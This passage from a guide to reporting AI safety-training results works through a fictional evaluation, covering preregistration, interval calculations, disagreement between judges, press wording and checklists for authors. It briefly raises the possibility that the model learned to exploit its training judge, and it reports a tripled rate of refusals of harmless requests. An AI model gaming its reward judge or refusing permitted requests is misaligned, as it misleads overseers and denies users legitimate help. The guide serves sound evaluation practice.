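The team has to set the last entry before it sees any results, because afterwards it could call almost any rise "modest". It should also write down what would make it drop the claim, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who test for dangerous abilities to do. The team will drop the claim if the 95% interval for the main outcome includes zero or if the second judge finds no fall.

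A developer can undermine such a plan by testing first and registering afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to rule this out. The researchers registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules, outcomes and thresholds on March 25, 2026, then ran the tests on six models that came out later. The fictional team could get similar protection by registering its plan before training the new version.

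*PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, lets evaluators revise a registered plan as long as they document and justify the changes. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of medical answers, includes a table comparing each planned analysis with the one the researchers ran. It discloses, for example, that they had planned to send each prompt alone but added a generic system prompt.

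### One table for the results

After the run, the team fills in one table, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Test | Old version | New version | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, one attempt | 60 of 500 (12%) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | down 9.6 points (6.5 to 12.9) | down 80% (63% to 89%) |
| Requests with a harmful response in ten attempts | 150 of 500 (30%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | down 16.0 points (10.9 to 21.0) | down 53% (40% to 64%) |
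| Harmful responses, one attempt, independent judge | 65 of 500 (13%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | down 8.0 points (4.5 to 11.6) | down 62% (40% to 75%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 15 of 500 (3%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | up 6.0 points (3.1 to 9.1) | 3 times as many (1.7 to 5.3) |

The intervals for the absolute changes come from Newcombe's method, which *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS* sets out. It combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. If the lower end for the old rate is l₀ and the upper end for the new rate is u₁, then:

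lower limit = (p₀ − p₁) − √((p₀ − l₀)² + (u₁ − p₁)²)

For the main outcome, the lower limit is 9.6 − √((12 − 9.4)² + (4.1 − 2.4)²) = 6.5 points. The upper limit is calculated in the same way from the other end of each interval.

Newcombe's method treats the two runs as separate samples, although both versions received the same requests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no results in small tests. If the old version also failed all 12 requests that the new version failed, that interval is 6.9 to 12.2 points. If the old version passed all 12, it is 6.3 to 12.8 points. The pairing makes little difference here, but the team should still publish how many requests each version failed that the other passed.

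The one-attempt result supports the original headline only for people who ask once. With ten attempts, the relative reduction shrinks to 53%, but the absolute reduction is larger. An attacker who tries ten times against the new version succeeds on 14% of requests, slightly more than the 12% for someone who tried once against the old version. The claim therefore has to include the number of attempts.

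The two judges roughly agree about the old version, but the independent judge finds twice as many harmful responses from the new one as the main judge does. At least 13 of the new version's responses must have passed the main judge and failed the independent one. The model may have learned to exploit the judge used to train it, or the independent judge's rubric may cover harms that the main judge's leaves out. The team should read those responses to find out. Either way, harmful responses became rarer, but the 80% figure depends on the judge.

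The increase in refusals of harmless requests is the strongest evidence against the claim. These refusals tripled, and even the lower end of the interval for the increase is above the three-point limit. Under its own plan, the team can't present the training as acceptable in its current form. The training did reduce harmful responses selectively. It removed 80% of them but only about 6% of the answers to harmless requests (a net 30 of 485), so the method is promising but needs more work.

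Some researchers already publish most of this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, reports attack success and over-refusal with 95% intervals and checks the main judge against others. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal (0.90 on the checked sample, or 0.75 after reweighting, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on attack success (0.40 and 0.46), mainly because the main judge also counted partial answers. If that pattern is common, a second judge is most useful for the harmful requests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), both main judges come from companies that made none of the tested models, which is a good rule for choosing a second judge. The study also leaves missing verdicts as missing instead of counting them as safe.

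### Sentences for the abstract, the results section and the press

The abstract needs one long sentence:

> Extra refusal training cut the rate of harmful responses to 500 harmful requests from 12% to 2.4% with one attempt per request, a fall of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 12.9). According to an independent judge, the rate fell from 13% to 5%. With ten attempts per request, it fell from 30% to 14%. The training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 9%, which exceeds our preset limit.

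A reader can work out the 80% from the two rates, so the team can leave it for the results section:

> We sent 500 harmful requests to the model before and after training. With one attempt per request, the main judge labelled 60 responses harmful before training (12%) and 12 after it (2.4%), an absolute reduction of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 12.9) and a relative reduction of 80% (63% to 89%). With ten attempts, the share of requests with at least one harmful response fell from 30% to 14%, a reduction of 16.0 points (10.9 to 21.0). A judge from another company, using a different rubric, labelled 13% of responses harmful before training and 5% after it with one attempt per request, a reduction of 8.0 points (4.5 to 11.6). Refusals of harmless requests rose from 15 of 500 (3%) to 45 of 500 (9%), an increase of 6.0 points (3.1 to 9.1), which exceeds the three-point limit in our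 plan. We excluded no responses. The main judge also scored responses during training, and we have not checked either judge against human labels. We trained the model once, so we don't know how much the result would vary with another training run. All requests were in English, and we did not test attackers who adapt to the training.

The second paragraph lists several gaps so that readers can allow for them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling which requests a model refuses, does this well. It states that more than 100 score files were missing for each of three benchmarks and that its code produced no confidence intervals.

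For the press, the team has to choose what to leave out. This version has 34 words:

> Our retrained chatbot gave harmful answers to 2.4% of dangerous test requests, down from 12%, but it refused 9% of harmless ones, up from 3%. Attackers with ten tries still got harmful answers to 14% of the dangerous requests.

It drops the intervals and the second judge but keeps the cost and the ten attempts, because those would change what a reader does. The abstract's wording matters too. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 medical trials from journal to newspaper. Spin appeared in the press release and the news in 16 of the 17 cases where the abstract contained it, and in 3 of the 24 where it didn't. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* found that the odds of exaggerated advice in the news were 6.5 times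 as high when the press release had exaggerated. Neither study was an experiment, so we can't conclude from them that careful wording would prevent exaggerated news, but authors do at least control their own abstracts.

### Two tempting versions

> Our training makes the model up to 80% safer.

"Up to" means the figure is the largest of three reductions (80%, 62% and 53%). "Safer" describes the whole model, but the figure measures only the fall in harmful responses. The model also now refuses three times as many harmless requests.

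> Harmful responses fell by 80%, and the model still answers 91% of harmless requests.

Both numbers are correct, but the loss is reported without a figure to compare it with, unlike the benefit. The model answered 97% before training, so "still" makes a drop sound like no change.

### A checklist for authors

1. Name the intervention and the comparator in the same sentence.
2. Give the number of requests, where they came from, and whether the model saw any in training.
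3. Give the number of attempts, and a result for more than one attempt if attackers can retry.
4. Name the judge and rubric, any part they played in training, and the judge's error rates on your own responses.
5. Print the counts for both versions, including blank and excluded responses.
6. Give the absolute and relative change, with an interval for the difference.
7. Put the over-refusal rate for both versions beside the benefit.
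8. List changes to the plan, and how many other tests, checkpoints or training runs you tried.

A file with one row per response also helps. Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving every prompt, response, score, failed call and retry, so that someone else can match the two versions request by request or apply a different judge.

### A shorter one for readers

1. What were the rates before and after?
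2. What is the comparator?
3. How many requests were there, and how many attempts at each?
4. Who judged the responses, and did the same judge help to train the model?
5. What happened to harmless requests?

If the text doesn't answer a question, the answer is unknown. The omission doesn't make the result false, and the authors may have done the work without mentioning it. Researchers compared reports of 56 cancer trials with the original protocols and found that every trial had properly hidden which treatment the next patient would get, but only 42% of the papers mentioned it.

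If a developer gives no over-refusal rate, buyers also shouldn't assume that the rate stayed the same. They can ask the developer, or send the product a hundred harmless requests of their own.

### Space, cost and secrecy

All this can fit in an abstract. Medical researchers face the same limit, and in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008) found that 250 to 300 words were enough for every item on their checklist, including harms, funding and the trial's registration. One of their model sentences gives the rate of each side effect for both the drug and the placebo. The fictional team's abstract sentence does the same for refusals in about 60 words.

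The cost of human labels is a more serious objection. For the single-attempt test, though, people would only need to read between 90 and 162 responses to check every one that either AI judge flagged, depending on how often the judges flagged the same ones. At two minutes each, that would take less than six hours. Harmful responses that both judges missed are harder to rule out. Even if people found none in a random sample of 100 unflagged responses, up to about 3% of all unflagged responses could be harmful, which is more than the new version's measured rate of harmful responses.

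A random sample of human labels can also correct the judge's overall rate. Arawjo's software uses prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose people find 4 harmful responses in a random 100 from the new version, and the judge finds 2 in the same 100. The corrected rate is 2.4% + (4% − 2%) = 4.4%. Arawjo advises against running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. With a moderately good judge, combining human and AI labels is about as informative as having 1.5 times as many human labels alone.

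The software accepts as few as 15 human labels, but that is too few for rare failures. If 2.4% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain no harmful ones about 69% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest starting instead with about ten responses of each kind, here harmful and harmless, and using the judge's errors on those to decide which kind to label more of. A team that cannot do any of this can still publish if it says, as the fictional team did, that it has not checked the judge.

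Companies often have good reasons to keep traffic data confidential, but a failure rate from a sample of conversations doesn't reveal how many conversations there were or what anyone wrote. Companies can sometimes release such figures. OpenAI has published the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, and Anthropic has published the share of real traffic that its classifiers refuse. A company that won't give its exact starting rate could give a range. If the rate was between 1% and 5%, readers would know that an 80% reduction lowered it by between 0.8 and 4 percentage points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers give their planned interpretation of the results to a credible third party instead of publishing it, and the same party could check the counts.

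Publishing attack details can help attackers, but readers don't need a working attack to interpret a rate. They need the type of attack, what the attacker could see and change, the number of attempts and the counts for each category. Nguyen and colleagues print all 50 of their test requests without reproducing any harmful responses that someone could act on. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of Kazakh test prompts, is more restrictive because some of its prompts concern child exploitation and self-harm. Researchers must describe their intended use and agree to a policy that forbids, among other things, using the prompts on live products without permission. Applicants can still lie, so the most dangerous material should stay with a few trusted testers.

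### A minimum version for small teams

A team of two or three people can do without an AI judge. It could send 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests once to each version, shuffle the 400 responses, and have someone label them without knowing which version wrote them. At a minute each, this takes about seven hours. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates Wilson intervals and compares two models on the same requests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the textbook intervals miss the true value far too often in small tests.

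Suppose that harmful responses fall from 12 to 2, and refusals of harmless requests rise from 3 to 9. The fall is 10 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 17.9, so the benefit is clear but its size isn't. The rise is 6 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 13.5. The team might be tempted to write "no significant increase in over-refusal". That would be correct, but the data also fit a rise of 13 points. It is better to print the numbers:

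> With one attempt at each of 100 harmful requests, harmful responses fell from 12 to 2 (10 points, 95% interval 2.9 to 17.9). Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 3 to 9 (6 points, −0.9 to 13.5), so we cannot rule out a substantial increase. One person labelled all the responses without knowing which version wrote them. We did not test repeated attempts or adaptive attacks.
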